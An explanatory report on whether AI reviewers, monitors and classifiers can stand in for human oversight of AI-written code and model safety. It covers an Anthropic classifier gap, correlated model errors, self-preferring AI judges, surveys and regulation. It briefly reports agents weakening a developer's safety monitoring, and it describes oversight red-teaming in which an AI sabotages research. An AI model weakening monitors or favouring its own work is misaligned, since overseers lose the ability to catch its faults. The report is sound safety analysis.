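Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding no other case as serious. At five minutes each, those 9.2 million would take one person more than 380 working years, so the company had no practical way to review them without AI. It discovered the original mistake only because an unrelated task happened to cover the same material, and it hadn't noticed the first three cases until it went back to look for them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) uses the episode to question the company's argument that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model.

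Tests of one AI tool against another have a related weakness. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so a harmful conversation that both miss lowers neither figure. Anthropic uses the ratings in addition to its other detection methods, and since June they have exposed large-scale misuse that those methods had not identified. An extra check can be worth having even when nobody knows what share of harmful conversations it catches, as long as no other check is relaxed because of it.

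Anthropic also asked a Claude model to review a draft of part of the August risk report. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and it finished in 24 minutes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, its review called the draft largely faithful but criticized one passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that the company had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A human reviewer could hardly have searched so much material in 24 minutes. But the review supplemented the work of the people responsible for the report, and they published without fully addressing it. The review would be a much weaker safeguard if they came to treat it as proof that the report was complete.

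### Eleven months without a classifier

In May 2025, Anthropic began to release models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The most serious lapse in its documents is that, until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The system that recorded the classifiers' flags was off for this traffic too, so no flags reached a reviewer.

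Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) appeared while the gap was open. It listed the classifiers among the company's protections and rated the risk that its models would help someone produce known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August the company changed its rating for that period to "low" and acknowledged that it had not considered the contractor platforms in the earlier report.

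Anthropic had openly chosen to rely on the classifiers and had explained why, but it failed to notice that one route had no classifier to rely on. Sun and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in projects whose configured AI reviewer had left no comments. Managers at the Washington Metro held a similar unsupported belief about their circuit-checking program.

A classifier that flags nothing is easy to mistake for a working one, because harmful requests are rare and most days should produce few flags. Blocking and recording also failed together, which makes this a common-mode error of the kind Sagan described. The company would probably have found the gap within days if it had regularly sent a known forbidden request through every route and confirmed that the classifier blocked it. This test is similar to planting faults for human reviewers, but it checks whether the tool is there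 at all.

Anthropic's later search for harm also depended on AI. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written on the platforms during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

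People therefore read 92 transcripts, and the conclusion about the rest depends on Sonnet 5. Anthropic has other reasons to think the gap did little harm, including that most of the conversations were short. Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts could show whether the model had missed many harmful ones, but would be unlikely to find a single dangerous conversation among millions. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

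### Other developers and outside reviewers

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, so developers can't assume that a monitor is still running just because no employee turned it off. The question also concerns other developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all agreed to take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a developer might act without its authorization.

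The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards, so comparisons between developers are unreliable. Anthropic's lapses are visible largely because it disclosed them. A developer that publishes less may have the same gaps or worse ones, or it may still have people reading most of its code.

Outside reviewers could help with this if they see more than the developer's description. METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment (model behavior that conflicts with what its developers intend), relying only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and note that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company made no redactions.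 They expect different terms in future under a newer Anthropic policy that gives independent evaluators more access. Reviewers who can examine the underlying records could sample what an AI filter has removed, which the developer's staff may not have time to do.

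## Tests of whether an AI reviewer catches another AI's errors

At Anthropic, Claude models write most of the code and other Claude models review it. People disagree about whether the writers and reviewers share blind spots. Experiments can help settle this by measuring a second checker's conditional miss rate, which is the share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses.

### How much a second check adds

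Suppose 1,000 faulty changes go through two AI reviewers, each of which misses 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 40 faults (4%) pass both. If the second misses 60% of the 200 faults the first let through, 120 (12%) pass both. The second reviewer catches 80% of the 1,000 faults in both cases, but in the second case it catches 90% of the faults the first caught and only 40% of those the first missed.

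The more accurate checker isn't always the better second checker. A person who misses half of all faults, including half of the 200 the first reviewer missed, would let through 100 of those, compared with 120 for the AI reviewer with shared errors.

A company can estimate the conditional miss rate by planting faults, running both reviewers separately on the same changes and looking only at the faults the first one missed. It needs many planted faults. With 100, the first reviewer would miss about 20. If the second missed 12 of those, the estimate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. To use real faults, people would have to search a random sample of the changes that the first reviewer passed, and they may overlook some of the same faults as the tools.

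Comparing the two reviewers' lists of findings cannot show whether they tend to miss the same faults. A company can use the overlap to estimate the total number of faults, much as biologists estimate the size of a wild population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. But this method assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, which is what the company is trying to find out. In the example with shared errors, each reviewer finds 800 faults and 720 are on both lists, which suggests a total of about 889 (800 × 800 ÷ 720). The company has found 880, so it would conclude that about 9 remain, when the real number is 120.

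### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another set of questions, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

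These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not conditional miss rates. But they matter when a model checks an answer by working out its own. Even if the checker's answer is also wrong, it will object unless both models made the same error. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

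Buying the reviewer from a different company may not help much. After adjusting for other features, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different developers. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

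Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that takes accuracy into account, since two good models will agree often simply because both are right. They started from an existing formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models "agree" when both are right or both are wrong. If their misses were unrelated, the two reviewers in the example would agree on 68% of faults, because both would catch 64% and both would miss 4%. With shared errors they agree on 84%, which is 16 points higher out of a possible 32, so their similarity is 0.5. A score of 0 means unrelated errors. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gave to each answer.

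The researchers then had nine models judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

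A study of 130 models found that errors became more similar as capability rose, even between models from different developers. The models date from 2024 or earlier and answered exam-style questions, so the results may not carry over to current models reviewing code. The study also can't show that similarity caused the higher scores.

### Models that prefer their own work

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) distinguishes self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own output over text by people or other models, from self-recognition, its ability to tell which output is its own. A model can favor its own output without recognizing it. If a model favors its own code because it would make the same assumptions again, hiding who wrote the code won't remove the bias.

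*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling a text as the judge's own work or as someone else's can bias the judge in either direction. Removing the author's name before an AI review is an easy precaution against bias from such labels.

A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated these cases from harmful ones and found that much of capable models' self-preference was legitimate. Harmful self-preference persisted, especially on tasks the judge had done badly itself. Stronger models made fewer of these errors but showed more bias when they made them. Reasoning at length before judging reduced the problem. These findings suggest that a model reviewing its own code is least reliable when the code is wrong.

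This bias could do harm where people still do better work than the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a manager asked a model with a harmful self-preference to choose between its own draft and an employee's better one, the model could choose its own and give her a favorable review of it.

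### Same model or different model

The closest tests of AI code review come from three experiments in 2026. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The share of those 55 that an AI reviewer accepted is therefore its miss rate on errors that the usual tests had also missed.

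The reviewers could read the surrounding code and run their own tests. Three effort settings controlled how much work a model did before it answered. At the highest setting, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong changes, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. At the lowest, Opus accepted 67%, Sonnet 65% and Haiku 78%.

At every setting, Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes. A company could therefore turn the effort down to save about 8 cents a review, and let through many more faults, without its programmers seeing any change in false alarms. In 18 of its 90 reviews at the lowest setting, Opus did no reasoning before answering, and it approved all 18 changes. Someone reading a log that records only verdicts could not tell those approvals from careful ones.

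Asking the same model again would have added little. Opus reviewed 20 of the changes a second time at the high setting and gave the same verdict on all of them.

The 45% may be too high. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been correct. The reviewers did better on the six changes that clearly broke a requirement. Opus also seemed to have memorized many of Django's official fixes. In reviews where this seemed decisive, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. Changes that resembled a memorized fix may have received less scrutiny, or they may just have been harder to judge.

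*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review should come from a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each. In a fresh session, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors. Another Claude session missed 86 of those 94 (91%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed 65 (69%).

That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of using a different model, because GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. It found 64 errors in total, while Claude's other two sessions found 37 and 29. Two GPT-5.4 reviews together found 52% of the errors and one review by each model found 57%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, did no better than Claude. Song used software to match the reviewers' findings to the planted errors and did not check the matches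 by hand, so all these counts are approximate.

Claude planted the errors deliberately. It would probably have more trouble noticing a mistake it made because it misunderstood the task, so the experiment may understate the risk of having a model review its own work.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models' unintentional mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each drafted solutions to 116 programming contest problems. A reviewer that could not run the code then read each draft and wrote the final version.

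| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

As a reviewer, Claude left 21% of Codex's faulty drafts unfixed, while Codex left 36% of its own. Claude and Codex each left 7 of Claude's 10 faulty drafts unfixed, though ten drafts are too few to support a firm conclusion. The reviewer's ability seems to explain these results better than its independence from the writer. Claude working alone did slightly better than Claude reviewing Codex, at about half the cost.

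Codex made Claude's work worse overall because it broke 13 working programs. In a real project, rerunning the tests would catch some of that damage. A reviewer that only comments can break code only indirectly, if a coding agent acts on its comments. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines a related tendency of AI reviewers to overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements.

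### Comparisons with people

None of the three experiments had people review the same work, so they can't show whether a person would have accepted more or less than 45% of the wrong Django changes. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people overseeing a coding agent also often missed defects that had passed the automated checks.

Xiang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Olausson and colleagues in which human debugging of AI-written programs worked substantially better than the models' feedback on their own code. The models were GPT-4 and others from the same period, so the result doesn't show how people compare with current AI reviewers.

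AI reviewers have a clearer advantage on work that people seldom examine. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI reviewers had read the code behind the results. One wrote of a possible fault in a paper's core data, "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out." But another scientist could not be certain that an AI reviewer was right without reading all the code, though it seemed to be. People may depend on an AI reviewer in such cases because they lack the time to check its findings.

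At the software company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of pull requests eventually received no human review. For those changes, an AI reviewer that catches half of the faults the tests miss is much better than no reviewer, and it is reasonable to rely on it. If the company also ended human review of the remaining changes, it would need to know how many of the AI's misses its human reviewers catch.

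### Test results that expire

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models before release, tracks the properties that allow a monitor to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In May the institute had said that existing oversight techniques largely worked well, but that they relied on features of current systems, such as reasoning in readable text, that later systems might not have.

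A monitor's recall can therefore fall after a company upgrades the agents being monitored, even if the monitor stays the same. The 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode's classifier applies to the agents it tested and may not hold for their successors. A company that approves reliance on a monitor should record which monitor and agent models it tested, and test again when either changes.

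Upgrading the reviewers as well may not restore the value of having two. Suppose each new reviewer misses 10% of faults instead of 20%, but their errors have become more alike, as the trend in Goel and colleagues' data suggests they might. If the second reviewer misses 80% of the faults the first missed, 80 of 1,000 faults pass both, down from 120. But the second reviewer now catches only 20 faults that the first missed, instead of 80. A manager who removes a human check because two AI reviewers read everything would then be relying on little more than one reviewer.

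### What benchmarks leave out

The tests cover only contest problems, short Korean documents and a single web framework, which are a narrow sample of the work companies do. They also leave out people, who may write code less carefully because an AI reviewer will check it, or read code less carefully because the AI has already checked it.

Suppose a company's programmers catch half of the faults that pass its tests, and the company adds an AI reviewer that misses 45% of those faults. If the programmers read as carefully as before, and their misses are unrelated to the AI's, about 23% of the faults escape. If they read only the changes the AI flagged, at least 45% escape, which is hardly better than the 50% before. The AI's benchmark score would be the same in both cases. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the best and worst models at high effort differed by about 5 percentage points, while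 the programmers' habits in this example make a difference of more than 20 points.

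## Surveys and written rules: whether anyone has to approve the reliance

In 2026 LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. According to Sean Michael Kerner's VentureBeat report on the survey (2026), 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organizations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42% said their organizations applied guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said each team decided for itself.

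CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer. It benefits from reports that agents are checking their own work, which is a reason for some caution about the 47% figure.

It also doesn't mean that people have stopped reviewing, since 82% in the same survey said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If the two figures cover the same respondents, at least 29% reported both. But some of that review may be shallow, because 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

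About three-quarters of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches the tool's false alarms but not the bugs it misses, because the tool leaves no comment on those to verify. Only 22% said their organizations track defects that reach production, so most would have no running count of the bugs their reviews missed.

The survey also asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Almost half (48%) named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it, although that scenario may not include a human approver.

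Sonar, which also sells code-checking software, ran a larger survey of more than 1,100 developers. In it, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% said they always verified it before committing it. So at least 48% did not fully trust the code but sometimes committed it unchecked, which illustrates Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

### What practitioners say about review

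Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied what practitioners write online to explain why people check less. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, they sampled 3,100 articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, used language models to label the claims in them, and built a causal theory largely by hand. In their theory, AI increases the amount of code to review, and reviewers cope by reading less deeply. AI-written code also looks polished, which makes them less wary. Shallow reading then leaves them with less skill and less knowledge of the code, which makes the next review harder. The accounting firm that lost its software went through a similar loop.

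The theory also applies to written policies. Practitioners argue that a rule requiring careful review makes people read more thoroughly but more slowly. Requiring human approval only for important changes should shorten the wait for other changes, while requiring it for every change should lengthen that wait.

These are proposals for others to test. The researchers describe their material as "discourse about review, not verified firsthand practice", and some of it may be AI-generated. Their repository data partly contradict the mood of the online discussion. The share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. But for 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who started the agent.

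Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries what they require before they will review an AI-written change. Two-thirds wanted it to pass its tests, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. If a change passed its tests and supposedly only reorganized existing code, 52% said they would probably accept it without further explanation when a person had written it, but only 20% when an AI had. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

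These reviewers describe themselves as wary, while the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often missed defects once the automated checks had passed. Both accounts could be accurate, since a reviewer can set strict conditions for opening a change and then skim it.

Only 18 of the 200 people who described a change in their habits mentioned using AI to help with review. The question was open-ended, so the others may have had a tool that comments on every change under review but found it too familiar to mention, or they may not have had one.

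Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. About three-quarters of the policies required human involvement, and half required contributors to disclose AI use. Such policies mainly address people who submit code, so a maintainer who gradually leaves his own checking to an AI reviewer would probably not break any of them.

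### Asking about a decision nobody made

Surveys are good at showing whether people know of a rule and whom they would hold responsible, but much worse at showing that nobody made a decision. An engineer who remembers no decision may have missed the meeting where it was made, and a manager who remembers one may be thinking of the decision to buy the tool. Someone who gradually started skimming has no single moment to recall, but may name one because the interviewer asked.

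Bodkin and colleagues quote a post by an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who wrote that staff had "really no choice" but to have another copy of a model read the first one's output. According to roon, people were still reading the code 1 to 1.5 model generations earlier. The researcher attributes the change to necessity and doesn't mention a decision. But this is one person's impression, and OpenAI may have formally approved the practice.

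Researchers could learn more by questioning engineers and managers at the same company separately. They would ask which checks the AI reviewer has replaced, and who agreed to that and when, then look for a record of the agreement. If engineers say the AI has replaced a check that their managers believe people still do, the mismatch is good evidence of informal reliance, even if nobody remembers how it began. None of these surveys compared answers this way.

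### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation standards require companies to establish whether they can rely on a tool before they do so. RTCA, a US standards organization, published DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, and its companion DO-330 in 2011. DO-178C calls for many checks, including reviews of the source code and tests of how the software handles abnormal input. If a tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of these required processes, and nobody verifies its output as the standard would otherwise demand, the company must "qualify" the tool by producing evidence that it is fit for that specific job.

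The amount of evidence depends on how dangerous a failure of the aircraft software would be and on what the tool could get wrong. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. Suppose a team that writes flight-control software of the most critical class adds an AI reviewer:

| How the team uses the AI reviewer | Qualification required |
|---|---|
| It comments, and engineers still do the whole required review | None |
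| It replaces the required check that code follows the company's coding rules, and nobody verifies its results | TQL-5 |
| The team also cites its clean results as a reason to drop a different required check, such as some tests of abnormal input | TQL-4 |
| It edits the flight code itself, and nobody verifies the edits | TQL-1 |

For TQL-5, the team would write down exactly what it relies on the tool to do, such as flagging every violation of 30 listed coding rules. It would then test the tool against that description in the setting where it will run. TQL-4 also requires evidence about how the vendor developed the tool, which the maker of a general-purpose language model might be unwilling to share.

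This process suits a simple rule checker. A language model may flag a violation in one run and miss it in the next, and nobody can write a complete test of whether a tool finds logic errors. The team also has to reassess a qualified tool when it changes, which is hard if a vendor updates the model without notice. A team could probably qualify an AI reviewer only for narrow tasks, if at all.

Under the rule, a team can still use the tool as in the table's first row and benefit from the extra bugs it catches. The team can't use it to save engineers' time until it has the evidence, even if the tool catches more bugs than the people it would replace.

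The rule works best when a company openly gives up a check. If engineers keep signing the review checklist but only skim whatever the AI reviewer has passed, they have reduced a required check, so on a strict reading the tool now needs qualification. But the records still show a complete human review, and an auditor who reads only the records would have no reason to ask whether the tool is qualified.

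### Bank guidance that leaves out the newest AI

In aviation, whether a company must qualify a tool depends on which check the company stops doing. US bank regulators have instead started from the kind of model a bank uses. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers testing, validation, monitoring and the use of vendors' models.

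The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a statistical fraud model that a bank uses to screen payments. If the bank replaces that model with a language model that flags suspicious payments, the guidance doesn't cover the new tool, even though the bank relies on it for the same check.

The guidance doesn't require a decision even for the models it covers. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

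The OCC addressed part of the gap in November with a framework for its bank examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). (The title uses the US government's new name for AI in general.) The OCC suggests judging risk by the possible consequences, how much the bank lets the software do on its own, and how closely people oversee it. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

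This is closer to the aviation approach, because a tool's role matters more than its technology. But the degree of human oversight drifts. A bank could rate a tool as lower-risk because an employee approves each result, and keep that rating long after the employee has stopped reading the results. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework also creates no supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner may ask who approved the bank's reliance on a tool, but the framework alone doesn't require the bank to have an answer.

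The OCC prepared the framework with AI's help and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Readers can't tell from that note how closely the person read the text.

### Article 14 and automation bias

The European Union's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires companies that provide such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

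A provider might try to meet Article 14's provision on automation bias with a warning in the manual and a training course. In Skitka's experiment, the closest test of this approach, such training made students follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice what the aid had missed. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that the law can guarantee people the chance to intervene, but not that they will still know when to. It also notes that EU data protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Regulators have made clear that a token human review doesn't get around this restriction. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the software and enough knowledge to judge the case.

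Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU delayed it with an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and Article 14 is in section 2. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products.

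Most of the AI reviewers that programmers use would fall outside Article 14 even then, because reviewing ordinary code isn't a high-risk use. Where the article applies, it requires human oversight, so a company can't satisfy it by having only another AI model watch the system. The company could still give the human overseer an AI monitor, and the overseer might come to depend on it.

### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

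Ben Green thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. As a result, he said, the policies legitimize flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the human who has the final say. If something goes wrong, that person may take the blame for a decision she had little real power to change.

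Green's alternative would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This approval would demand much more than a signature, because the agency couldn't count a human check as a safeguard without testing it.

Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that human overseers are unreliable but proposes protections like those democracies use for public officials. Democracies assume that officials will sometimes fail, so they limit terms, share decisions and allow outside scrutiny. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to specify when oversight can work. They argue that overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge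 of the situation, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. An organization could check for some of these conditions before relying on a person.

There is also evidence that human review sometimes prevents many errors. When YouTube sent its reviewers home in 2020, the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. But those reviewers' main job was to judge videos directly, while Green wrote mostly about officials who receive an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it.

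His criticism applies readily to software. A company whose handbook says "a person reviews every change" can use that sentence to reassure customers about code that AI agents write and AI reviewers check. If people barely review the changes, deleting the sentence would at least show customers what they are relying on. But it could also remove the last reason for anyone to read the code, so the company should first find out how many problems people still catch by reading it.

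### Proposed remedies

The easiest proposal to carry out is to reopen approvals from time to time. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, points out that a tool can keep its approval while its role changes, for example when staff start treating its advice as the decision. She proposes "functional continuity review", in which a company periodically confirms that a tool still does the job the company approved it for. A vendor update, a new supplier or a new connection to other software could trigger a review. Such a review would have helped a firm notice that Claude Code's default had changed to auto mode. But it depends on staff knowing what they rely on, and nobody has tested whether it works.

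Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that would directly test people's understanding at companies that build the most advanced AI. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains a model, and study it. They then question the people responsible, at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. The staff must explain the design, the code's behavior and the reasons for their decisions without AI's help. At least one of them must be able to answer on every important point, although nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does. If they fail, the company must hold back anything that depends on the work until they have filled the gap in their understanding.

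If staff lacked adequate understanding of a quarter of all projects, auditing 17 projects at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share were 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. A single failure would show that the problem exists but not how common it is, since one failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 30%.

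The meetings would take little staff time, about 77 hours if three people attended each of 17 meetings. The auditors would cost far more, because they need expertise similar to that of the company's own engineers, access to its code and a long introduction to its systems. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that staff might cram, that auditors who depend on the company for work might be lenient and that competition could push companies to weaken the audits. They also expect people to take more care if they know an audit may come, but the earlier experiments with pilots only weakly support this.

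No company has yet tried comprehension audits. Passing one would not prove that a team catches bugs, since a person can explain a design well and still miss a fault in the code.

Planting problems measures that more directly. Bodkin and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Chan and colleagues, called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI to undermine the company's research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, and sees whether the oversight in daily use catches it. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated oversight. To address this, a company could also plant faults for its human reviewers, much as airport security agencies insert fictional images of weapons into X-ray scans.

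This is the best-established of these methods as a measurement, but nobody has tested it as a way to keep code reviewers alert. It also requires more planted faults than a company might expect. Twenty are enough to distinguish a team that catches 70% of them from one that catches 20%, but detecting a smaller decline takes more. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, the company would need about 90 faults before the fall and another 90 after it. Someone also has to make sure that every planted fault is removed before release.

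Chan and colleagues also propose re-examining defects that got through and recording how much human and automated review each had received. This method uses real faults and doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but it finds problems only after they have done some harm. It also needs records that most organizations in the LeadDev survey apparently don't keep.

The results are also easy to misread. Suppose that of 10,000 changes, 7,000 had only AI review and 3,000 also had human review. Later, 50 defects are found, 30 of them in the AI-only group. That group has the lower defect rate, one in 233 changes compared with one in 150 for the changes that people also reviewed. A list of defects would still make AI-only review look worse, because 60% of the defects are in that group. The rates don't show which kind of review is better either, because the company probably sent its riskiest changes to people.

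The remaining proposal is that people regularly work without the tool. The World Economic Forum piece compares this to pilots regularly flying without the autopilot, and recommends that organizations require it rather than leave it to individuals. The idea follows from Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade, but nobody has tested it on people who work with AI reviewers. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason for doubt. After the AI was introduced, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, yet they found adenomas in a smaller share of those patients than before. If the AI caused that drop, frequent work without the tool was not enough to prevent it. Deliberate practice might do better, especially if people learned afterward what they had missed.

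Switching a tool off also lets more faults through. In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, the inattentive team let 32 bad changes escape with the tool running and would have let 160 escape without it. If that team handled 10,000 changes a month and turned the tool off for one working day in 20, about six more bad changes would escape each month.

The team could avoid most of that harm by delaying the tool's comments instead of turning it off, as Tufano and colleagues suggest. Reviewers would then see what they had missed before anyone merged the code. But at a company where AI writes tens of thousands of changes a day, people could review only a small sample this way.
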